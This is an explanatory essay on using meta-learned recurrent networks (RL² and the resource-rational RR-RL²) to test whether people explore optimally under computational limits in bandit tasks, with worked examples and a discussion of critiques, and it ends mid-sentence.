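# Meta-learning as a test of whether people explore optimally within computational limits

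## What it means to explore well with limited computation

Meta-learning trains a system on many related problems so that it learns new ones better. Cognitive scientists use it to model human learning. They train an artificial neural network until it works as a learning algorithm itself, then compare its choices with people's. One question they study this way is whether people explore (try options whose value they do not yet know) as well as possible with limited computation. The central study is Binz and Schulz's *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Meta-learned models of cognition* (2024), by Binz, Dasgupta, Schulz and three colleagues, makes the general case for the method. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it with 22 commentaries.

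### Bandit tasks and the best possible policy

Researchers study exploration mostly with the bandit task, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options and can learn their average rewards only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and researchers often call the options "arms". Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, give an everyday version. A visitor spends a few weeks in an unfamiliar city, eats out alone every evening, and wants as many good meals as possible from a set of similar Chinese restaurants. Going to the restaurant that looks best so far is exploitation, and going to another to learn about it is exploration. Exploring makes more sense early in the stay, when the visitor has more evenings left to return to any good restaurant they find.

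Exploring is valuable when what it reveals can improve a later choice. Suppose the visitor has two evenings left and knows that restaurant A serves a good meal 52 percent of the time. Restaurant B is new, and the visitor considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, so the chance of a good first meal there is 50 percent. A would be the better choice if only one evening remained, but with two it is better to try B first. Two visits to A give an average of 1.04 good meals. A first visit to B gives an average of 0.5. If that meal is good, the expected rate at B rises to two thirds and the visitor returns. If it is bad, the expected rate falls to one third and the visitor goes back to A. The expected total is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.667) + (0.5 × 0.52), or about 1.09.

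The same reasoning, carried backwards from the last choice to the first, gives the Bayes-optimal policy: the rule of choice with the highest expected total reward, given a stated distribution of possible problems. (A policy is a rule that turns the history of choices and rewards so far into the next choice.) For a problem with n choices and rewards r₁ to rₙ, it is the policy π that maximises

E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ],

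where the average E runs over all the problems in the distribution and all the outcomes they can produce.

The best choice depends heavily on the assumed distribution of good and bad options. Steyvers and colleagues describe a game with four options in which two of ten choices remain. The player has never tried the first option, has had one success and one failure with the second, two successes in five tries with the third, and a single failure with the fourth. If good options are common, the best choice is the first option. If they are rare, it is the third, and for assumptions in between it is the second. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether a person who picks one of these three has made a mistake.

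A computer can do the whole calculation for small games. Steyvers and colleagues had to represent only 35,876 distinct states for a game with four options, fifteen choices and outcomes that were either good or bad. But the work grows exponentially with the number of options and choices, as Zhang and Yu point out in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (2013). Exact formulas for the optimum exist only in a few special cases.

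### Three strategies written by hand

Because the optimal strategy is usually too hard to compute, researchers have proposed simpler rules. Each rule below starts from an estimate Q(k) of option k's average payoff.

Boltzmann choice, also known as softmax, makes an option likelier the better it looks:

P(k) = exp(Q(k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Q(j)/τ).

The number τ is the "temperature". When it is close to zero, the option with the highest estimate is chosen almost every time; when it is large, all options are about equally likely to be chosen. Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration*, contrast this with a cruder rule, ε-greedy, which takes the option with the highest estimate most of the time and otherwise picks any other at random. Unlike ε-greedy, Boltzmann choice tries a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one.

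The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes the option with the highest sum:

choose the k with the largest Q(k) + βσ(k).

In this version, σ(k) is the standard deviation of the learner's belief about option k's average payoff, and β sets the weight given to that uncertainty.

Thompson sampling also uses the learner's whole belief about each option, but brings in chance. The learner draws one value at random from each belief and then acts as if the draws were the truth:

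draw Q̃(k) from p(Q(k)) for every k, then choose the k with the largest Q̃(k).

Suppose option A has an estimated payoff of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and option B has an estimated payoff of 4 with a standard deviation of 3. Boltzmann choice with τ = 1 picks B about 27 percent of the time, whatever the uncertainties. UCB with β = 1 picks B every time, because 4 + 3 is more than 5 + 1. Thompson sampling with normally distributed beliefs picks B about 38 percent of the time. If further tries shrank B's standard deviation to 1 and left its estimate at 4, UCB would switch to A and Thompson sampling would pick B only about 24 percent of the time.

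UCB is a form of directed exploration, which means choosing an option because it is more uncertain. Boltzmann choice and Thompson sampling are forms of random exploration, which means letting chance influence the choice. Thompson sampling also depends on uncertainty, but Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, distinguish it from UCB by the kind of uncertainty involved. For two options, UCB depends on relative uncertainty, the difference between the options' uncertainties, whereas Thompson sampling becomes noisier as their total uncertainty grows.

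Their experiment separated the two. In a brain scanner, 31 people chose between two options, each labelled "safe" (the same payoff throughout a block of trials) or "risky" (payoffs that varied around a fixed average). People clearly leaned towards the risky option when the other was safe, as directed exploration predicts. When both were risky, their choices followed the difference in value less closely than when both were safe, as Thompson sampling predicts, but the evidence for this was weak in such a small sample (p = 0.07). A model that combined UCB with Thompson sampling fitted the choices better than either alone.

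People may choose a worse-looking option because they computed the options' values imprecisely, rather than because they were trying to learn something. Fox and colleagues cite a bandit study in which this imprecision explained most such choices. They also point out that researchers usually assume participants estimate a value for each option, but some learning rules that fit behaviour well don't use such values. It is therefore safest to use "random exploration" as a name for a pattern in the choices, which could come from a useful strategy, a limit on computation, or a strategy that suits the limit.

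### From the optimum to the best use of limited resources

Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990, is a standard way to ask why people behave as they do in such tasks. The researcher states the goal, describes the environment, derives the best behaviour from the two, and compares it with what people do. If the prediction fails, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Chater and Oaksford, in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (1999), contrast this approach with a tradition in which the mind can look like an arbitrary collection of mechanisms with equally arbitrary limitations. On their view, cognition is closely adapted to its environment. The description of the environment is essential because "best" has no meaning until someone says which problems the learner is likely to meet. Binz and colleagues cite a mathematical result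 that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

Bandit tasks should suit this method very well, since the experimenter sets both the goal and the environment. Yet people fall short of optimal play even in simple ones. Steyvers and colleagues gave 451 participants at the University of Amsterdam 20 games each, with four options and fifteen choices per game. Average rewards fell between those of random and optimal play and overlapped considerably with both. The researchers also calculated what an optimal choice would have earned in each situation participants faced, and the total was close to that of optimal play from the start. People's errors must therefore have been spread over many choices rather than caused by one early mistake.

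The same researchers then asked which of four models best described each person. About half the participants came closest to win-stay lose-shift, a rule that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure, so it requires remembering only the last outcome. Most of the others split fairly evenly between a rule that favours the option with the best record so far and the optimal model. Even the optimal model was lenient, because it allowed for occasional lapses and for different assumptions from person to person about how common good options were.

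Zhang and Yu reanalysed these data and reached a different conclusion. Their best model combines a "forgetful" form of learning with a choice rule called the knowledge gradient. The learning part assumes that payoff rates can change, with a fitted rate of about one change every five trials, although the rates were fixed and the experimenters had told people so. The choice rule adds to each option's expected reward the value of what one more try would teach, multiplied by the number of choices left. It calculates that value as if the next choice were the last chance to explore. This takes far less computation than full planning, and the rule still favours exploration when many choices remain.

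These two analyses are hard to reconcile. Zhang and Yu found that people often left an option that had just paid off, which win-stay lose-shift forbids and optimal play almost never requires. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team set up the rule. Steyvers and colleagues gave each person a lapse rate, whereas Zhang and Yu allowed no lapses and, in their main comparison, fitted the models that had parameters to all participants together. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence against win-stay lose-shift as a description of particular individuals. Their top-ranked model also did not fully reproduce how often people stayed with a successful option.

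In Zhang and Yu's model, people fall short of the optimum both because they hold a false belief about the environment and because they don't plan far enough ahead. Rational analysis can account for the false belief by changing the description of the environment. Short-sighted planning is harder to account for, because Anderson's method made only minimal assumptions about limits on computation.

Resource rationality puts those limits into the standard itself. It is the hypothesis that people make the best possible use of limited computational resources. Lieder (2020), in the summary of a doctoral thesis, defines rationality on this basis and traces the mathematics to "bounded optimality", an idea that Russell and Subramanian developed for artificial intelligence in 1995. There is a methodological motive as well. Infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation of behaviour, as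 Lieder and Griffiths note in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). Some researchers narrow the field by assuming what the mind can and cannot do, others by assuming that it is well adapted, and resource-rational models use both constraints. In a bandit task the new standard is to

maximise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ] over all policies π with cost(π) ≤ C,

where C is the limit and the cost may be memory, thinking time or some other resource.

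The policy that solves this problem may use a different strategy from optimal play, rather than the same strategy with added noise. A learner that can keep only a running average for each option has no measure of uncertainty from which to calculate a UCB bonus, so it may do best to explore at random. A learner with more resources can track uncertainty and use it to direct its exploration. Binz and Schulz build their hypothesis on this point. Earlier work had shown that people mix directed and random exploration but had done little to explain when and why they rely on each. If people make optimal use of limited computation, the mixture should depend on how much computation they have and on the task, since a short game, for example, leaves less time to benefit from exploring.

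### Meta-learning as a way to find the limited optimum

This hypothesis is hard to test. Even if UCB fits a person's choices well, it may not be the best use of that person's resources, because another rule that requires the same amount of computation might earn more. Comparing five hand-written models shows only which of those five earns the most. The hypothesis also risks circularity, because if the limit can be anything, almost any poor performance will count as optimal under some limit. Researchers therefore need to fix the limit and find the best strategy within it before they can test whether people are optimal.

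Meta-learning searches through training rather than by hand. The learner is usually a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, so it can retain some information about earlier events. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Meta-learning involves two processes that run at different speeds.

- The **outer loop** is the slow training that sets the weights. The researcher draws a bandit problem from the training distribution, lets the network play it, and uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights in the direction of higher total reward. This repeats over a great many problems.
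- The **inner loop** is the fast learning that the finished network does within one problem, with its weights fixed. After every choice the network receives the choice and its reward as input, its internal activity changes, and the new activity determines the probabilities of the next choice.

In the restaurant example, a bad meal at B changes the trained network's activity, but not its weights, and this changes the probability that it visits B again. The size of that change is not specified by a researcher but results from training, and in particular from the training distribution, which acts as a prior. A network trained in cities full of good restaurants should be more willing to try a new one. If the network is flexible enough and the training succeeds, its policy approximates the Bayes-optimal one.

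A researcher can then restrict the network, for instance by making it smaller, and retrain it to find the policy that yields the most reward within that restriction. Binz and Schulz did this with a network called RR-RL², capping the information needed to store the learning algorithm.

Binz and colleagues claim that meta-learning was in this case a direct path to the hypothesis that people try to explore optimally with limited resources, and that hand-written models for the same question would have been more intricate. This is plausible as a claim about convenience, but it is weaker than saying that hand-written models cannot address the question. It also comes from a group that includes both researchers who wrote the exploration study. Training can take hours or days and must be repeated whenever the assumed environment changes. More seriously, Binz and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees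 that a fully trained network has reached the optimum, and they cite cases in which training failed to find it. For simple bandit tasks, one can compare an unrestricted network with the exact solution. That comparison cannot establish whether a limited network is optimal, because the best policy under the limit is a different one.

The word "meta-learning" also covers different research, on how people and animals improve as learners. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow found that monkeys adapted their way of learning to the structure shared by the many tasks they had worked through. A meta-learning model can serve as a theory of that process, and it then has to explain the course of the training too. Binz and colleagues mainly advocate meta-learning as a tool, where training is just a means of obtaining the finished network. They think it unlikely that human learning-to-learn works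 like the gradient-based methods that engineers commonly use to train networks.

Binz and Schulz use meta-learning to study exploration. If their network explores as people do, that is evidence about the strategy people use and perhaps about why it is a good one. This similarity would not show whether people got the strategy from evolution, from childhood or from the first few rounds of the experiment. Research on that question would have to follow behaviour over much longer periods than a session of bandit games.

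## Why training can produce an optimal learner

A trained network is never given Bayes' rule, so it is not obvious why it should approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. The training algorithm only scores the network's outputs and adjusts its weights to raise the score. The reason this can work is easiest to see for prediction, which involves no exploration.

### The best possible prediction

Binz and colleagues use the example of a biologist who has discovered an insect species, measured three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. They assume that the average lengths of insect species are normally distributed with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. Individuals vary around their species' average, μ, with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

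Bayesian inference weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 1/9, or 0.111, and each measurement has a precision of 1/4, or 0.25. The best estimate of μ is therefore

(0.111 × 10 + 0.25 × (16 + 12 + 15)) / (0.111 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 13.8 cm.

This is below the sample average of 14.3 cm because the prior pulls the estimate towards 10. The remaining uncertainty about μ has a variance of 1/0.861, or about 1.16. The next insect will also differ from its species' average, which adds a variance of 4. The prediction for its length therefore has a standard deviation of √5.16, or about 2.3 cm.

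The normal distribution with mean 13.8 and standard deviation 2.3 is called the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions for every possible μ, weighting each by how plausible that μ is given the three measurements.

The statistician John Aitchison proved in 1975 that no other way of predicting does better on average. His measure of success is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever then happened. Write x₁:ₜ for the first t observations and q for any rule that turns them into a distribution for the next one. The theorem states that

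p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ) is the q that maximises E[ log q(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ) ],

where p is the posterior predictive distribution. The average E runs over species drawn from the prior and insects drawn from each species.

The proof compares p with any rival r after one history of observations. By definition, p is the distribution of the next observation x given that history, so the rival's average advantage is Σ p(x) log(r(x)/p(x)). Because log y is never more than y − 1, this sum is at most Σ p(x)(r(x)/p(x) − 1) = Σ r(x) − Σ p(x) = 1 − 1 = 0. The rival's average advantage is not positive after any history, so it is not positive when averaged over all histories.

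Suppose the biologist ignored the prior and, after these three measurements, predicted a mean of 14.3 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The average loss per prediction would be about 0.057 nats higher than the optimal prediction's (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The prediction is slightly too high, and it is too narrow because the 2 cm leaves out the uncertainty about μ.

### Turning the theorem into a training objective

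Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, connected this result to the training of networks with memory. Aitchison's theorem concerns the best rule among all possible rules. Training searches only the rules that a network can produce with some setting Θ of its weights, and it replaces the exact average E with an average over simulated species:

maximise over Θ the average of log q(next length | lengths so far, Θ).

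For the insects, a round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a species average μ from the prior, then draw a series of lengths around it.
2. Reset the network's memory and feed it the lengths one at a time. After each, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next.
3. Calculate the log probability that this output gave to the length that came next.
4. After a batch of species, adjust the weights to raise the average score.

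The network never receives μ, but Ortega and colleagues explain that the simulated data contain the effect of Bayes' rule. If the simulation ran long enough, thousands of species would happen to begin with lengths of about 16, 12 and 15 cm. Species that seldom produce such lengths would be rare in this group, in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. The fourth lengths in the group would therefore have a mean of about 13.8 cm and a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm, and a network would have to output those numbers to get the best score on them.

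The network's memory has to keep only what matters for the next prediction. For a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, that is the number of heads and the number of tails. The best prediction for heads is

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2),

which is also the formula behind the expected rate of two thirds at restaurant B after one good meal. Heads followed by tails leads to the same prediction as tails followed by heads, so the memory can treat the two as one. Training does not force it to, however. Ortega and colleagues note that networks with different random starting weights can end up with different internal states, some of them redundant. Two networks may therefore predict equally well by different internal means, and good predictions alone do not reveal which means a person uses.

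Another limitation is that the score is an average, so a mistake after a rare history hardly lowers it. A network can therefore be close to optimal on average and still predict badly after, say, three insects of 25 cm. Ortega and colleagues give a similar warning about sequences longer than those in training. Psychologists sometimes give participants unusual sequences because these distinguish well between theories, but a trained network is least reliable as an approximation of the optimum on such sequences.

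### When choices bring the information

In a bandit task the learner's own choices determine what it gets to observe. The standard way to handle this is the Bayes-adaptive decision problem, which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, set out for reinforcement learning in general. It treats the learner's belief as part of the situation the learner is in. The belief b is a probability distribution over the unknown payoff rates, given everything seen so far. Choosing option k brings a reward r and moves the learner from b to a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule. With m choices left, the value of being in belief b is

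Vₘ(b) = the maximum over k of E[ r + Vₘ₋₁(b′) ], with V₀ = 0.

The equation contains no bonus for exploring. Zintgraf and colleagues stress that the optimal policy reduces uncertainty only as far as doing so raises the expected total reward within the time available.

The restaurant problem with two evenings left is a two-choice game of this kind. Suppose now that option A is known to pay 0.55 on average instead of 0.52, while B is as uncertain as before:

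- A first: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
- B first: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.667) + (0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 1.108

Trying B first is still better, but only by about 0.008. It would be worse if A's expected reward were above 5/9, or about 0.556. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.5 for a single choice and about 0.591 for three, so a longer game justifies giving up more immediate reward for information.

The equation is simple, but the number of beliefs to evaluate grows very quickly. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) gives a formula for this number when each option either succeeds or fails. With a horizon of 100, the formula gives about 3.8 million evaluations for two options, 1.1 billion for three and 171 billion for four. The two-option case is therefore quite manageable, and *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) shows that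 researchers can solve much larger two-option problems than they commonly believe.

Other bandit tasks are harder in ways that faster computers do not fix. If payoffs can take any value, there are infinitely many possible beliefs. If the options' payoffs are related, trying one changes the learner's beliefs about the others. Zintgraf and colleagues add that Bayes' rule is often too hard to apply exactly, and that a learner may not know what form the unknown quantities take. According to *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025), most recent methods still maximise a more tractable substitute for their actual objective.

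The Gittins index is a famous shortcut that gives each option a score that depends only on that option's own record. Picking the option with the highest score is Bayes-optimal in an endless game where later rewards count for progressively less. It is not always optimal when the number of choices is fixed, as it usually is in experiments.

### How RL² approximates the solution

In 2016, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to Reinforcement Learn*) and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*) each proposed training a network on the whole problem instead of solving the equation. The method is called RL² because a slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network to be a fast one.

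The method uses the outer and inner loops described earlier. The network's memory lasts for the whole game and resets when a new bandit problem begins. The training algorithm raises the total reward per game, so giving up reward early can increase that total if it leads to better choices later. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 two-option games of 100 choices each. When they withheld the rewards from its input, its choices were no better than chance, which confirms that it had been learning from rewards within each game.

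Linking RL² to Bayes-optimality requires no counterpart to Aitchison's theorem, because RL² maximises expected total reward, which the Bayes-optimal policy maximises by definition. RL² does so only over the policies that its network can express. The network's only information about which bandit problem it is playing is the history, but that is enough to compute the belief b. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that such networks can in principle learn the optimal policy by encoding the belief in their memory.

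What the network learns depends heavily on the training objective. Ortega and colleagues also describe a network that learns from an expert who knows each problem's payoff rates and always names the best option. The network isn't given those rates, so it scores best by assigning each option the probability that it is the best one. If it then chooses with those probabilities, it is doing Thompson sampling. In the two-choice game above, Thompson sampling earns about 1.07 on average, less than taking A twice. The same network could become a random explorer if training rewards it for matching the expert, or a Bayes-optimal one if training rewards its total payoff.

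### Two conditions for reaching the optimum

A network trained in this way becomes optimal only if some setting of its weights produces the optimal policy and training finds that setting.

Binz and colleagues consider the first condition fairly unproblematic, because a sufficiently wide neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The network must also have enough memory. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that in a bandit task where each option succeeds or fails independently, the network only needs to remember the number of successes and failures for each option. If the order of events also matters, the number of histories the network must tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

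The second condition is harder to meet. Nothing guarantees that it holds, and Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption". But Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks came very close to the exact solution on small problems.

Choice is harder to train than prediction because nobody tells the network what the right answer was. In the two-choice game, trying B first earns more than taking A twice only if the network then stays with B after a success and returns to A after a failure. A network that tries B and then always stays earns 1.0 on average, and one that tries B and then always returns to A earns 1.05, both less than taking A twice. Early in training, the reward signal therefore discourages exploring, because the network has not yet learned to use what it finds out. But it has little chance to learn this if it never explores. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*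 identifies this circularity as a general obstacle.

Researchers can reduce the risk that the network settles too early on a poor policy by keeping its choices random at first. Ortega and colleagues suggest starting with completely random choices and gradually lowering the randomness, as in Boltzmann choice with a falling temperature. Wang and colleagues reward the network for varied choices and shrink that reward to zero during training. Both methods give the network experience with every option before it settles on a policy, but neither guarantees that it settles on the best one.

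The reward signal is also weak. If both options pay 1 or 0, someone would have to play about 60,000 games each of "A twice" and the optimal plan before the expected difference between them reached two standard errors. Training algorithms have ways to reduce this noise, but a network that never learns to try B doesn't explore at all and still gives up less than one percent of the available reward. A near-optimal total is therefore weak evidence that a network explores optimally, so researchers who want to compare its exploration with people's need to check its choices.

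An experiment by Duan and colleagues separates the two conditions. In games with 50 options and 500 choices, RL² earned an average of 438.9, against 463.7 for an approximate version of the Gittins index. When they trained the same type of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it performed as well as that method. The network could evidently represent a better policy than the one reward-based training had found. RL² did better in shorter games, earning 83.5 with 10 options and 100 choices, slightly more than the Gittins method's 82.8. It could exceed the Gittins method because the index is optimal for an endless game with discounted rewards, and these games had a fixed number of choices.

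### The value of writing the problem down

Even if both conditions hold, a psychologist might ask why a network is better than an explicit Bayesian model. Binz and colleagues answer, in part, that training still works when exact inference is intractable or when nobody can write the inference problem down. For example, writing a formula for an insect's length seems infeasible because length depends on age, genes and climate, but a large database of measurements could still supply training sequences. They contrast this with a Bayesian model of how people learn relationships between quantities, whose designers assumed that 98.8 percent of relationships are linear, 1.1 percent quadratic and 0.1 percent of some other nonlinear form. The model fitted people well, but those figures are hard to justify as a description of the world.

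In *Probabilistic Programming versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition*, one of the 22 commentaries, Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the argument from intractability. Bayesian modellers have long used approximations, such as drawing random samples from the posterior distribution, and these have described well how people reason in problems too hard for exact inference. This objection is sound, and Binz and colleagues had largely granted it by calling the choice between approximations an empirical question. Binz and colleagues' example of an intractable case is also unconvincing. They replace the normal prior over species averages with an exponential one, but the posterior is then a normal distribution cut off at zero, which is easy to compute.

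Ong and colleagues raise a more important objection, about problems that nobody has written down. They argue that "having to specify an inference problem is not a limitation, but a virtue". Székely and Orbán make the same point in another commentary. A stated prior is a hypothesis about what people expect, and if it fits their behaviour, the researcher has learned something about them. A network trained on collected data also has a prior, but it remains implicit in the data.

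This matters less as the learner observes more. In the insect example, the prior mean carries 31 percent of the weight after one measurement, 13 percent after three and 2 percent after twenty. In many bandit games, people get only a few tries at each option, so their prior expectations can strongly affect their choices.

In their reply, Binz and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A researcher can write down a distribution of problems, train a network on samples from it, and compare networks trained under different assumptions. For example, they could train one network on bandits with fixed payoff rates and another on bandits whose rates change, then see which behaves more like people who act as if the rates were changing.

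This answers the objection for most bandit studies, because the researcher has to define the training problems anyway and their distribution is as explicit as any Bayesian prior. It is less convincing for data gathered from the world. Binz and colleagues see the special strength of their method there, but other commentators question how anyone could justify the choice of such data. Even with an explicit distribution, the learning rule is hidden in the network's weights. The insect formula shows directly how the influence of the prior shrinks with each measurement, but the researcher has to test a network to find this out. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of a formula to inspect is perhaps the method's greatest drawback.

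## How a limit on computation is built into the training

Binz and Schulz's RR-RL² ("resource-rational RL²") adds one constraint to RL², that the finished learning algorithm must fit within a specified amount of storage.

### The constrained objective

Training gives each weight in RL² one exact value, but it gives each weight in RR-RL² a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. The RR-RL² network draws a value for each weight before it plays. A small standard deviation means the weight has to be close to a particular value for the network to play well, while a large one means the value hardly matters.

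Training looks for the distribution q that will

maximise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ] subject to KL[ q(W) || p(W) ] ≤ C.

W stands for all the weights, and q(W) is the distribution over them that training adjusts. The average E now runs over draws of the weights as well as bandit problems and their outcomes. Before training, the researcher fixes p(W), a prior distribution over the weights. This prior is separate from the training distribution, which acts as a prior over bandit problems. C is the cap, measured in nats.

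KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved away from p:

KL[ q || p ] = E[ log q(W) − log p(W) ], with W drawn from q.

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as training makes the weights more specific than the prior.

### What one weight costs

Take a single weight whose prior is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training gives it a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the divergence is

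KL = ln(1/s) + (s² + m²)/2 − 1/2.

For m = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.303 + 0.130 − 0.5, or about 1.93 nats (2.8 bits). Most of this comes from the first term, which grows as the weight becomes more precise. If the network could tolerate twice as much noise in this weight (s = 0.2), the divergence would fall to 1.25 nats. It is zero for a weight whose distribution matches the prior. Because the weights have independent distributions, the network's total is the sum of their divergences.

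The divergence counts as a description length because there are ways to transmit the weights in about that many nats. Binz and Schulz mention two, including minimal random coding, in which a sender and a receiver share a long list of values drawn at random from p. The sender looks for an entry that is plausible as a draw from q and transmits only its position in the list. The more q differs from p, the rarer such entries are and the longer the list has to be. It needs roughly e^KL entries, so stating the position takes roughly KL nats. For the weight above, e^1.93 is about 7, so about one in seven draws from the prior would be suitable.

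### Training under the cap

The network is small, with one layer of 128 gated recurrent units. Each unit has adjustable "gates" that control how much of its previous activity it keeps, and this type of unit is standard. The network outputs the probabilities of the next choice and an estimate of the reward still to come.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a bandit problem from the training distribution and a set of weights from q.
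2. Play the whole game with those weights.
3. Compare the rewards with the network's estimates. Make choices that turned out better than estimated more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, and correct the estimates.
4. In the same adjustment of q's means and standard deviations, also push the divergence down, with a force β.
5. Raise β if the divergence is above C, and lower it if the divergence is below C.

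The number β, called a dual variable, sets the penalty for each nat the network uses. While the network is over its cap, β keeps rising until the penalty for some of the precision in the network's weights exceeds the reward that precision brings. When the network is under its cap, β falls and the network can use more nats. At the optimum, β equals the extra reward per choice that one more nat would bring.

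Binz and Schulz trained each network on one million batches of 32 games, or 32 million games in total. They report that all networks had converged by the end and that their final description lengths matched the targets. Average performance also improved as the cap rose, as expected. But networks that all fell somewhat short of the best policy for their caps could show the same pattern, so this doesn't establish that each one is optimal within its limit.

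### Why the number of nats is not a file size

Binz and Schulz used the prior from Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, instead of a standard normal prior. It is uniform on the logarithm of a weight's size, so a weight between 0.01 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 1 and 10. With this prior, the penalty depends only on how large the noise in a weight is relative to the weight's mean. Kingma and colleagues interpret this penalty as a limit on the number of significant digits stored for each weight.

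Three weights with the same relative precision show that the difference is considerable. The last column uses the same approximation as Binz and Schulz, from Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov's *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

| Mean | Standard deviation | Cost with standard normal prior (nats) | Cost with log-uniform prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.11 | 2.23 |
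| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 12.50 | 2.23 |

The log-uniform prior, however, isn't a proper probability distribution, because it spreads its probability evenly over infinitely many orders of magnitude and the total is infinite. No code can be built on it. *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) explains that the divergence from such a prior contains an infinite constant, and only the rest can be calculated meaningfully. Molchanov and colleagues therefore set the divergence to zero, by convention, for a weight that is pure noise. The 2.23 nats in the table are measured from that zero point.

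One could make the prior proper by restricting it to a finite range of sizes, but the description length would then depend on the range chosen. Doubling the range on the logarithmic scale adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to every weight. A gated layer with 128 units has 3 × 128 × 128 = 49,152 weights for its internal connections alone, so the total would rise by about 34,000 nats, more than three times the largest cap that Binz and Schulz tried (10,000).

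Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, raised a related objection to using this prior in ordinary network training. They proved that it generally produces a posterior that cannot be normalised, and concluded that the standard arguments from Bayesian inference and description length cannot explain why the method yields networks with few active weights. They suggested treating the divergence as a penalty that pushes the weights' means towards zero and increases their noise.

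RR-RL² can work with a penalty of that kind because the infinite constant is the same for every network with the same architecture and prior, so it cancels in comparisons between them. A network with a cap of 1,000 nats can use up to 900 more nats than one with a cap of 100. That does not mean it has ten times the storage, and neither figure is comparable to the length of a computer program or the capacity of a brain.

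The convention does show roughly how tight the caps are. At 2.23 nats per weight, a cap of 100 nats allows about 45 weights of the precision in the table, and a cap of 10,000 nats about 4,500. The rest would have to be noise, and since noisy weights disturb the network's play, training works best if it shrinks them towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues used the same penalty on image-classifying networks and in one case removed all but one in 280 weights with a negligible loss of accuracy.

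### Storing an algorithm and running it

A limit on description length restricts the number of bits needed to store an algorithm, which Binz and colleagues, following the information theorist Thomas Cover, call algorithmic complexity. Computational complexity is the time, memory or effort needed to run the algorithm. An algorithm can be low in one and high in the other. The equation for the Bayes-optimal policy takes a few lines of code, but solving it can take billions of steps. Looking up an entry in a table that lists the best choice for every possible history is quick, but storing the table takes an enormous amount of space.

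Most resource-rational models limit computational complexity, for example by allowing only a few random samples from a belief, rather than algorithmic complexity. Binz and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of measuring algorithmic complexity. Its classic measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and no algorithm can compute it in general. Both kinds of complexity are easy to limit in a neural network. The weights hold the algorithm, so restricting their precision or number limits algorithmic complexity. The activations hold the network's memory during a game, so restricting them limits computational complexity.

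Halving the layer from 128 units to 64 halves the number of activations and also cuts the internal connections to a quarter, from 49,152 to 12,288. RR-RL² doesn't change the number of units, so a network trained with a cap of 100 nats has the same 128 units as one with a cap of 10,000 and, as trained, does the same arithmetic before each choice. The activity of the network with the lower cap may carry less useful information about the game, but only because its weights are too imprecise to make better use of that activity.

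This also means that description length in RR-RL² is a much narrower measure than the length of the shortest program. A network that has to respond after a fixed, small amount of arithmetic can't use the short program for the Bayes-optimal policy. Description length here measures how precisely the weights of one particular network have to be set, and the cap limits that precision. A strategy with a short description in this network might have a long one in a network with a different structure.

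*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses a similar method to cap the average number of bits of information that a policy uses per episode. A policy that uses little information from its observations can meet this limit even if it takes a lot of storage. Binz and Schulz cite this work for its method of adjusting the penalty, but they cap storage instead.

### The 2019 forerunner and a model with two costs

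The idea of penalising the description length of a meta-learned bandit player first appeared in Binz and Endres (2019), *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* They also trained a gated recurrent network on two-option bandits and gave every weight a distribution. Their network learned to predict the total reward that would follow each choice, and it always took the option with the highest prediction. The training objective was

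accuracy of the predictions − β × KL[ q(W) || p(W) ].

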